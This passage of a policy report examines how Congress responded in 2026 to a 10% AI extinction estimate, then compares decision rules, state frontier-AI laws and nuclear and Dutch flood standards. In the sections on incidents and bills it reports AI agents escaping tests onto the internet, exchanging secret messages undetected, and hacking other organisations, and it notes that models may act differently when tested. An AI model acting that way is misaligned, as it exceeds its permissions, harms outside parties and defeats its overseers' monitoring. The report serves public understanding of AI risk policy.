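| Answered with a bill already under way | Rep. Ted Lieu (Democrat, California); Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas); Sen. Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas) |
| Asked for a committee or a special session | Sen. Ruben Gallego (Democrat, Arizona), Lieu and Rep. Bill Foster (Democrat, Illinois); Rep. Anna Paulina Luna (Republican, Florida) |
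| Demanded action without naming a measure | Sen. Mark Kelly (Democrat, Arizona); Rep. Johnny Olszewski (Democrat, Maryland) |
| Promised to make it a priority in 2027 | Rep. Joe Morelle (Democrat, New York) |
| Urged caution | Rep. Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) |
| Discounted the speaker | An unnamed Democrat |

The empty first row is the most informative. Reporters quoted only some of the members who spoke, so others may well have repeated the 10%. But the members in these stories reacted to a danger rather than a probability. Kelly wanted Washington to "wake up and take this seriously", which he could equally have written about a 1% or a 50% risk. Schumer's closing statement in 2023 also contained none of the figures he had asked his experts for.

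Several members used the warnings to promote something they already wanted. Lieu pushed for his bill, which would require developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into every AI system. On the television programme *The View*, Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", a phrase that covers much more than extinction.

Moran and Lieu drew different messages from the warnings but backed the same measure. Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking", yet he had introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu.

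#### The member who thought Coxon was wrong

One Democrat, a ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party on a committee), told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong." The legislator added that anyone bringing "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility".

For a listener like this, a higher estimate can be less persuasive than a lower one. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 0.1%. If an expert says 1%, she finds him sensible, gives his figure a weight of 0.3, and moves to 0.37%. If another expert says 10%, she thinks he is a crank, gives his figure a weight of only 0.02, and moves to about 0.3%.

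Her reasoning can be sound. If she can't judge the science herself, an extreme claim is some evidence that the speaker is unreliable, particularly if earlier visitors made similar claims that came to nothing. But a legislator who applies this rule to everyone can never learn of a danger that really is extreme. She could check whether other experts give similar figures before deciding that this one has discredited himself, though the sceptics among them would partly support her. Coxon's post, as quoted, also gave a near date but no percentage, so the ranking member might have reacted differently to a carefully stated 10%.

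Despite their disbelief, this legislator agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, a temporary panel on a single subject, because it could "do that work for me". People whose probability estimates differ by a factor of a hundred can still support a proposal to study the problem. This makes such a proposal easier to pass than a ban, but it also means that support for it is a poor indication of how seriously people take the risk.

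### Trump and Johnson

The people with the most control over federal legislation were among the least alarmed. On 10 September, Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction but was concerned that the United States might fail to "win AI" and fall behind China, according to the longer version of the Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). He gave no probability for either risk.

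Officials under him were blunter. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the warnings as little more than fear of data centres and change, packaged in well-written tweets, according to The Korea Daily, citing Bloomberg. Michael is an appointee, and he was hardly a neutral judge of Anthropic's staff, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk and Anthropic had sued.

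Johnson neither endorsed the warning nor attacked it. Luna had asked him to convene a special session on AI. On 13 September he told CNN that he preferred a "partnership" with AI companies and played down his own role (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). The AI-related bill he planned to bring to the floor that week was a narrow one on data centres. As Speaker he largely decides what the House votes on, so his lack of urgency mattered more than dozens of statements from members without that power. The House was also due to sit for only four more days before the November election.

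None of this shows what either man privately believed. Johnson might have thought that extinction was very unlikely, or that it was a serious risk the companies were better placed to manage.

### The briefing of 16 September

Sanders had written to his fellow senators the day after Coxon's post. In the letter he pointed to the post and asked for "SERIOUS discussions". Curi reported that the briefing would last an hour, from four to five in the afternoon, with three speakers:

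- Geoffrey Hinton
- Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI
- Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models

Stan noted that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme. Senators were therefore unlikely to hear the estimates of zero that industry participants had reportedly given Schumer. The programme also had no prominent sceptic, such as one of the forecasters who put the probability of extinction well below 1%. If the senators asked for probabilities, the choice of speakers probably made the answers higher.

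Cotra could tell senators what AI agents had already done, which they could check against logs and company statements, unlike Hinton's 10–20% forecast.

The meeting was private, and published accounts of it include no probabilities. The Associated Press confirmed a week later that Sanders had hosted colleagues for the briefing. Tegmark told Fox News Digital afterwards that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington and that he wanted an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves new medicines (Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He spoke at the briefing and campaigns for regulation, so his impression is weak evidence that any senator changed their mind.

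### The bill of 23 September

A week later Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

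The first definition is broad. People generally use "superintelligence" for AI that reasons better than humans, but the ban would also cover a system that only matched humans across many tasks.

The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons.

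The published definitions are based on what a system can do, so a company could not escape the ban by showing that its system had only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would not have to show that the chance was 10%.

Sanders didn't base his public case on the percentage either. He told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and that it was irresponsible to let companies continue when their leaders admitted to losing control. These comparisons replace human extinction, which has never happened, with events that voters remember. They also change the probability, because a Chernobyl-scale disaster is much closer than extinction to the event that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of happening by 2050.

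Some of the bill's supporters inside the industry used words that imply a higher probability than Hubinger's. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" on the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who also endorsed the bill, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", which would fit almost any probability.

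Others who took the danger seriously held back. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, focused on an agreement with China covering inspections and safety standards.

Sanders and Casar were proposing to imprison people for building superintelligence, and Trump had moved further from that position. The day before, he had told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that whoever won superintelligence would win.

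### Did the number cause any of this?

Coxon's post clearly caused some of the reaction, since Sanders cited it in his letter. The reaction is harder to attribute to the 10% figure, because at least four other things could explain it.

#### Bills that came first

Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September, five days before anyone in Congress could have read Hubinger's post. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the plan at the time. The announcement already included the permanent ban, the temporary pause, the new federal agency, the 20-year prison term and the search for international agreements. The bill unveiled on 23 September contained all of these, so the 10% estimate can't have produced its main provisions.

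The bipartisan Senate bill has a similar history. LaCasse, citing Semafor, wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the safety bill that Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating with Cruz and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican. But Whitford (2026) had reported on 30 July that Klobuchar and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess.

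According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relayed a Punchbowl News report, the three senators had been close to a proposal when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions. The talks began before the resignation, which may have revived them or sped them up.

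#### Incidents with AI agents

Members had been reacting to real events for weeks. The 3 September announcement (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) described over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that had gotten onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. The announcement did not give a probability of extinction.

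The letter of 10 August to Johnson asked for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies because OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their test models had hacked other organisations (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, called the company's conduct "reckless" and asked for answers by 1 October. As Common Dreams reported, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. The bill would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

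The incidents explain the content of these measures better than the 10% estimate does. The hearings, questions to a company and guidelines for agents were all responses to something that had gone wrong, and they would make sense even to a member who thought there was no chance of extinction.

#### The resignation

In an interview carried by the public broadcaster TPT, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar was asked why Coxon's warning had drawn attention when so many others hadn't. "I think because he's quitting the industry, frankly," Ramkumar said, and he also mentioned the severity of Coxon's claims.

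This fits the idea that people believe a speaker more when he gives something up to speak. But Coxon, who gave up his equity, offered no percentage. The percentage came from Hubinger, who kept his job at a company preparing to go public, which led some people to suspect marketing. Coxon's sacrifice was therefore no evidence of whether Hubinger's figure was right.

Axios judged that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger replied in support of Coxon. His post contained the percentage, a senior scientist's endorsement and the sentence "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and any of the three could have had this effect.

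#### The election

The November elections gave members reasons both to speak about AI and to delay acting on it. Foster said that AI was consistently among the top issues for voters in his district, if not the top one. Many Democrats promised to deal with it in 2027 if they won a majority, and Morelle said that Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. Possible 2028 presidential candidates were also publishing AI plans, including Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, who announced his on 22 September.

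Voters often worried about things other than extinction. In a poll that Cappelletti cited, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. A candidate could therefore gain from criticising AI companies without believing that AI posed a risk of extinction.

The strongest evidence against the number as the main cause is that Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 25% were already public before September 2026, and neither had set off a comparable rush of statements from Congress. Congress responded very differently to a probability of about the same size once agents had escaped their tests, a researcher had resigned and an election was two months away. The number may still have added to the alarm, but it was evidently not enough by itself.

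### What advanced by December

The Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill looked the most likely to pass. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week, and that people close to the talks considered it the only realistic chance of AI safety legislation before the elections. OpenAI supported the negotiations and had emailed congressional offices the day before to urge action. Anthropic, whose own staff had raised the alarm, was sceptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups. They warned that the talks might leave the industry to police itself.

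The Sanders–Casar ban was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It would also have needed Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

Neither proposal had become law by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer, members had by then put forward three other major plans to regulate the most advanced AI, and none of those had become law either.

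The select committee had wide support among House Democrats, but it depended on their winning a majority and could not begin before the new Congress met in January 2027. Some members had privately objected that it would intrude on existing committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided when the warnings appeared, though Politico described him as open to the idea.

California moved faster. By about 10 September its governor, Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, had signed two laws, one on independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models and one on a register of AI auditors. The post was only two days old by then, so the legislature is very unlikely to have passed them in response to it. On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. That order followed the warnings, but it brought forward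 a duty that legislators had already created.

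## How a probability becomes a legal duty

Congress spent the autumn of 2026 discussing a 10% chance of extinction but passed no law in response. To base a vote on a probability, legislators need a rule for deciding when a risk is large enough to act on. Members can use different rules, so whether they agree on the probability does not determine whether they vote the same way on a bill.

### Three rules for acting

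Under the expected-loss rule, a legislature should pass a law if

cut in probability × loss > cost of the law

A legislature that uses a fixed threshold should act whenever the probability of catastrophe is above a set level, such as 1%. One that follows the precautionary principle should act against a grave and irreversible danger once it has credible reason to suspect one, whatever the probability. Governments endorsed a mild version of this principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A strong version forbids a technology until its makers prove it safe.

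Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a law would halve its probability. One witness puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 10%. On the first figure the law removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, worth $5 billion. On the second it removes 5 points, worth $500 billion. The table shows whether each rule supports the law, using a threshold of 1% and strong precaution:

| Cost of the law | Stated risk | Expected loss | Threshold | Precaution |
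|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1 billion | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | No | No | Yes |
| $20 billion | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | No | No | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |

A legislator who uses expected loss needs to know which witness is right only if the law costs between $5 billion and $500 billion. With either witness's probability, she should support a cheaper law and oppose a more expensive one. If she and a colleague both accept 10% but still disagree about the $1 trillion law, they disagree about which decision rule to use.

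A probability threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for a law's cost or whether the law works. Strong precaution has the same fault and can also contradict itself. If banning a technology might itself cause a disaster, for example by delaying a vaccine, the principle would both require and forbid the ban. Calculating expected loss avoids these problems but requires the most information, including a monetary value for the disaster's harm.

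For extinction, the dollar value placed on lives can outweigh every other consideration. If Congress valued each of 340 million American lives at $10 million, halving even the sceptical witness's 0.1% risk would be worth $1.7 trillion, enough to justify almost any law that actually did so.

The benefits of AI are just as hard to price. *The Economics of p(doom)* models a benevolent planner who can accept a chance of immediate extinction in return for AI that raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner's choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. With future benefits discounted at 3% a year, the results are:

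| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so a rich enough future can make up for a large risk of having no future. Above 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get, and the planner has much less to gain by gambling. A planner with a coefficient of 1 would accept a 10% risk, and one with a coefficient of 2 would refuse even 0.1%. (The paper's text gives the middle result as 0.0028%, but its table shows 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%.)

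Most estimates of individual behaviour put the coefficient above 1, so the economists favour the lower limits. They also warn that people's attitude to their own spending may be a poor guide to humanity's attitude to extinction.

### The one percent doctrine

A famous threshold in American politics comes from Dick Cheney. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a November 2001 meeting about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. By Suskind's account, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Cheney had served ten years in the House of Representatives, but he was speaking as vice president about a security operation rather than about legislation.

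A 1% chance of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, which can justify taking the risk seriously. But expected loss is no reason to treat the attack as certain, because doing so would multiply that figure by 100 and make a response that killed 50,000 people look worthwhile.

The doctrine also makes it impossible to rank dangers, because officials must treat both a 1% threat and a 50% threat as certain. If a military response had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, they would have to treat that war as certain too.

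Under a 1% threshold, legislators would have to treat the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% as a certainty, while the typical superforecaster's 0.38% would require no action. Whether the threshold is met could also depend on how a survey words its question. The public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, so a threshold would require action under the first format and rule it out under the second. The expected-loss rule might still justify an inexpensive law under either format.

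### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that legislators shouldn't use such probabilities at all (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology). They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they do object to using the forecasts to justify public policy, especially burdensome restrictions such as limits on releasing AI models openly.

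They start from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a probability must therefore be able to explain where the probability came from. They think a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, none of which works for extinction from AI.

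The forecaster could count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but we can't tell from either how likely humans are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

She could instead calculate the risk from a theory. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid strike, but scientists can extrapolate its frequency from thousands of recorded small impacts and estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. This works because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and no accepted theory covers either.

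A forecaster could also ask people to trust her judgement because her earlier forecasts were good. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring rules. If the true probability is 0.1% and she says 1%, her Brier score is worse by an average of (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081.

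Suppose two forecasters know every true probability, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably from Brier scores that the other forecaster is better. With the logarithmic score, another common way to score forecasts, it would take about a hundred million.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up.

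That last incentive is weaker for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would survive to score them. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic for this reason.

Policymakers may not learn much from the numbers anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times smaller. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

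### Replies

The philosopher Huw Price had answered part of this argument a year earlier in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), a response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against launching. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch without large statistical trials to show how large the risk was. Price argues that decision-makers often have only imprecise and contested probabilities, and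 must use them because doing nothing is also a choice.

The comparison only partly supports Price's case. The shuttle had flown 24 times, and engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, so they had the beginnings of a reference class. Price accepts that AI forecasters have less evidence but considers this a difference of degree.

He also responds to the objection that his principle would let anyone stop anything by inventing a big enough disaster. He thinks this objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor deny that those probabilities mean anything, so this reply won't persuade them.

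Price puts the heavier burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, because a mistaken dismissal could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions, because the state would be taking away freedom. Price himself notes that criminal courts place the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person does such serious harm. A legislator can accept both positions by requiring little evidence to investigate a danger and more to ban something.

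Other replies dispute the essay's conclusion. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. Another reader objected that p(doom) has no clear "no safety work" baseline, since companies make their products controllable in order to sell them.

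Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events are useful and can inform policy. Even inaccurate probabilities can be useful, because comparing them can make people explain why they disagree.

#### Which steps hold

Extinction has no reference class, but parts of the risk do. Investigators can count how often AI agents break out of test environments and how often novices complete laboratory tasks with AI's help.

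The claim about theory also holds, although *The Economics of p(doom)* offers a formula. It combines the chances that transformative AI arrives, takes over, is misaligned from the start, or starts out aligned but can't correct its goals later. If each is 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%, and if each is 30%, it is under 5%. The paper presents its inputs as illustrations, and a formula whose result falls by three-quarters after such modest changes doesn't give a court or a voter much of an explanation.

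A track record can reveal a forecaster's errors about rare events. Mixing rare events with ordinary ones hides those errors, so a test made up only of rare events would reveal them sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens. If her forecasts were right, the odds against that result would be more than 20,000 to 1, so she is almost certainly overestimating. For extinction, however, nobody can assemble 1,000 comparable events, and in the 2022 tournament people's accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to how much long-term risk they predicted.

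The duty to justify restrictions is a political principle, so evidence can't prove it. The principle gives a legislator good reason not to ban something when the only support is an expert's estimate of "10%". But she might still justify a restriction by pointing to incidents, failed tests or a gap in existing law.

### Omaar's advice

Hodan Omaar declined to give a p(doom) at Schumer's 2023 forum. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she wrote that when experts disagree, policymakers are "unable to know which group is right about the future" and must deal with the possible risks anyway.

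She doubted that an international panel modelled on the IPCC would help, because research on AI safety was too young and the panel might find only a "brittle consensus". She instead proposed an institute modelled on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on tests for artificial general intelligence, watch for a system that passes them, and plan what to do next.

This plan doesn't require senators to agree on a probability, and it would produce evidence that both sides could use. But a detector helps only if it gives a warning while people can still respond, and companies would not be required to take part.

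Omaar's comparison with fears that a particle accelerator would create a dangerous black hole is also weaker than it seems. Physicists could reassure the public because cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic as the accelerator's for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. They had a reference class and a theory, both of which AI forecasters lack.

### What the state AI laws measure

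Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, and none of the three uses a probability. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

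- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Harm from information that is already publicly available elsewhere doesn't count, nor does lawful activity by the federal government.

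The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The wording also appears in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The enacted Illinois definition is "virtually identical" to the other two, and the law takes effect on the same date as New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

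The laws give exact numbers for things that people can measure. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. The laws set no numerical threshold for the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure, and require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

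The event they chose is also far smaller than extinction, and closer to the smaller disaster that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel thought more likely than not by 2050. A legislator could therefore reject every estimate of extinction and still vote for all three laws.

#### Who draws the line

Large developers have to publish a safety framework that explains how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. They choose these thresholds themselves, so one company might act when a model can help a novice make a virus, and another only when a model can help an expert make a new virus.

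Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors will check whether a company has followed its framework and met its other duties, not whether the remaining risk is below a numerical limit.

New York came closer to making a duty depend on the size of the risk. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final act contains no such ban.

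All three states also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could apply to a company that published a probability it didn't believe. But the laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that an estimate was unreasonable when nobody can check it.

Courts could eventually give "material" a rough numerical meaning. In 1980 the US Supreme Court had to decide when a workplace chemical posed a "significant" risk, a word its lead opinion drew from a law that contained no number. Under that opinion, a one in a billion chance of death clearly wouldn't count, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant, which still left a factor of a million between the two examples.

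### The federal proposals

The three main proposals in Congress in December 2026 follow the same pattern. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original bill would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and its duties would depend on the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the bill, has since put forward a revised version.

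Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares the revised bill with the other two:

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | What would trigger government action |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Sets no binding federal safety standards | A finding that a model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat, California) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | An application for release, or a finding of danger |
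| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators' findings, or harm to third parties |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of these provisions, as reported, depends on a stated probability of catastrophe, and neither does the Sanders–Casar ban.

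The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could still bring expected loss into court. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a person has a duty to take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Courts that follow him rarely use numbers. They ask whether a reasonable person would have taken the precaution, and after an accident they can at least see what went wrong.

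The regulator would have a harder decision, because it would have to judge whether a model is dangerous before any disaster had happened. It could decide case by case or set its own numerical limit, as the US nuclear regulator did.

### Nuclear safety goals

The US Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but doesn't attach a probability to the phrase. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supplied numbers in a 1986 policy statement, seven years after it stopped relying on the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall risk.

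One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. Americans' annual risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 at the time, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. A similar goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Nobody can observe a probability of 5 in 10 million directly, so NRC staff mostly work with the probability of serious damage to a reactor's core. Their benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If 100 reactors all ran exactly at that level, they would average one such accident a century.

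A plant that misses one of these goals doesn't automatically break the law. The NRC uses them to judge whether a new safety rule is worth its cost and whether a plant may change its equipment or procedures. Engineers' judgement and fixed design requirements still apply, which protects the public if the calculated probability is wrong.

### Dutch flood standards

The Netherlands went further and gave its probabilities legal force. After a storm flood killed more than 1,800 people there in 1953, the government appointed a commission to decide how high the dikes should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig proposed that engineers keep raising a dike until the next increase would cost more than the expected flood damage it would prevent.

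Suppose a flood would cause €20 billion in damage, and a higher dike would cut its annual probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Expected damage falls from €20 million to €2 million a year, so the work is worthwhile if it costs less than €18 million a year.

Since 2017 Dutch law has set annual flood probabilities for each stretch of the country's main flood defences. Parliament put these standards in the Water Act, and in 2024 they moved to a decree under a newer environmental law. Each stretch has a warning level and a maximum, which is usually about three times as high. If the maximum is 1 in 1,000, the authorities start planning repairs at about 1 in 3,000, because strengthening a dike takes years. Most warning levels are between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000, but the level for the dike beside the Borssele nuclear power plant is 1 in a million.

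The standards combine expected loss with a fixed threshold. By 2050, nobody living behind the main defences should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. If a flood would kill 1% of the people in a neighbourhood, allowing for evacuation, its annual probability can be no higher than 1 in 1,000. The law sets stricter standards where a flood could kill many people at once or cause exceptional damage.

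### What makes the numbers workable

Engineers can't observe a Dutch dike for 10,000 years, so they extrapolate from more than a century of water-level records to rarer storms. They can also test the soil and model how a dike would fail. This resembles the method Narayanan and Kapoor accept for asteroids. The nuclear industry also uses evidence from smaller failures. Operators test pumps and valves regularly and report serious faults, and NRC analysts estimate how close each event came to damaging a core.

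| | Dutch floods | US reactors | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can count | Water levels, dike tests | Equipment failures, near misses | Incidents, test results |
| How they get from there to a disaster | Statistics of extreme storms, models of dike failure | Chains of equipment failures | No accepted method |
| Who has to act | Public water authorities | Plant operators | Developers, mainly by reporting and following their own frameworks |
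| What they can change | Height and strength of a dike | Equipment and procedures | Safeguards with an unknown effect on the risk |

Enforcing a legal limit on probability depends on institutions as much as on data. Dutch regional water authorities must assess their flood defences at least every 12 years by a method that the national government prescribes. Without a common method, an authority short of money could choose the calculation that makes its dikes look safe. The authorities levy their own taxes, and a national programme pays for most of the strengthening. The NRC can send a plant's risk estimate back for correction, and its inspectors work at the plant. If Congress limited the risk of extinction from AI to 1 in 10,000 a year, no agency would have an agreed way to decide whether a company had broken the law.

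A numerical limit on a narrower failure would be easier to enforce. Suppose a regulator required that an AI system give dangerous help with a virus in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to trick it. If testers made 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeded, they could be about 95% confident that it met the limit. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk to the species from AI. Showing a rate that low with the same confidence would take some 30 million attempts, all unsuccessful. Such tests would also cover only the kinds of attack that the testers tried, and the results would mean little if the system behaved differently when it recognised a test.

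The state laws will add to the data by requiring California to publish anonymised summaries of serious AI incidents every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. After several years, regulators may be able to say how often particular safeguards fail and set limits on those failure rates. They would still need an accepted method for estimating the probability of extinction from those rates before they could set a limit on p(doom).
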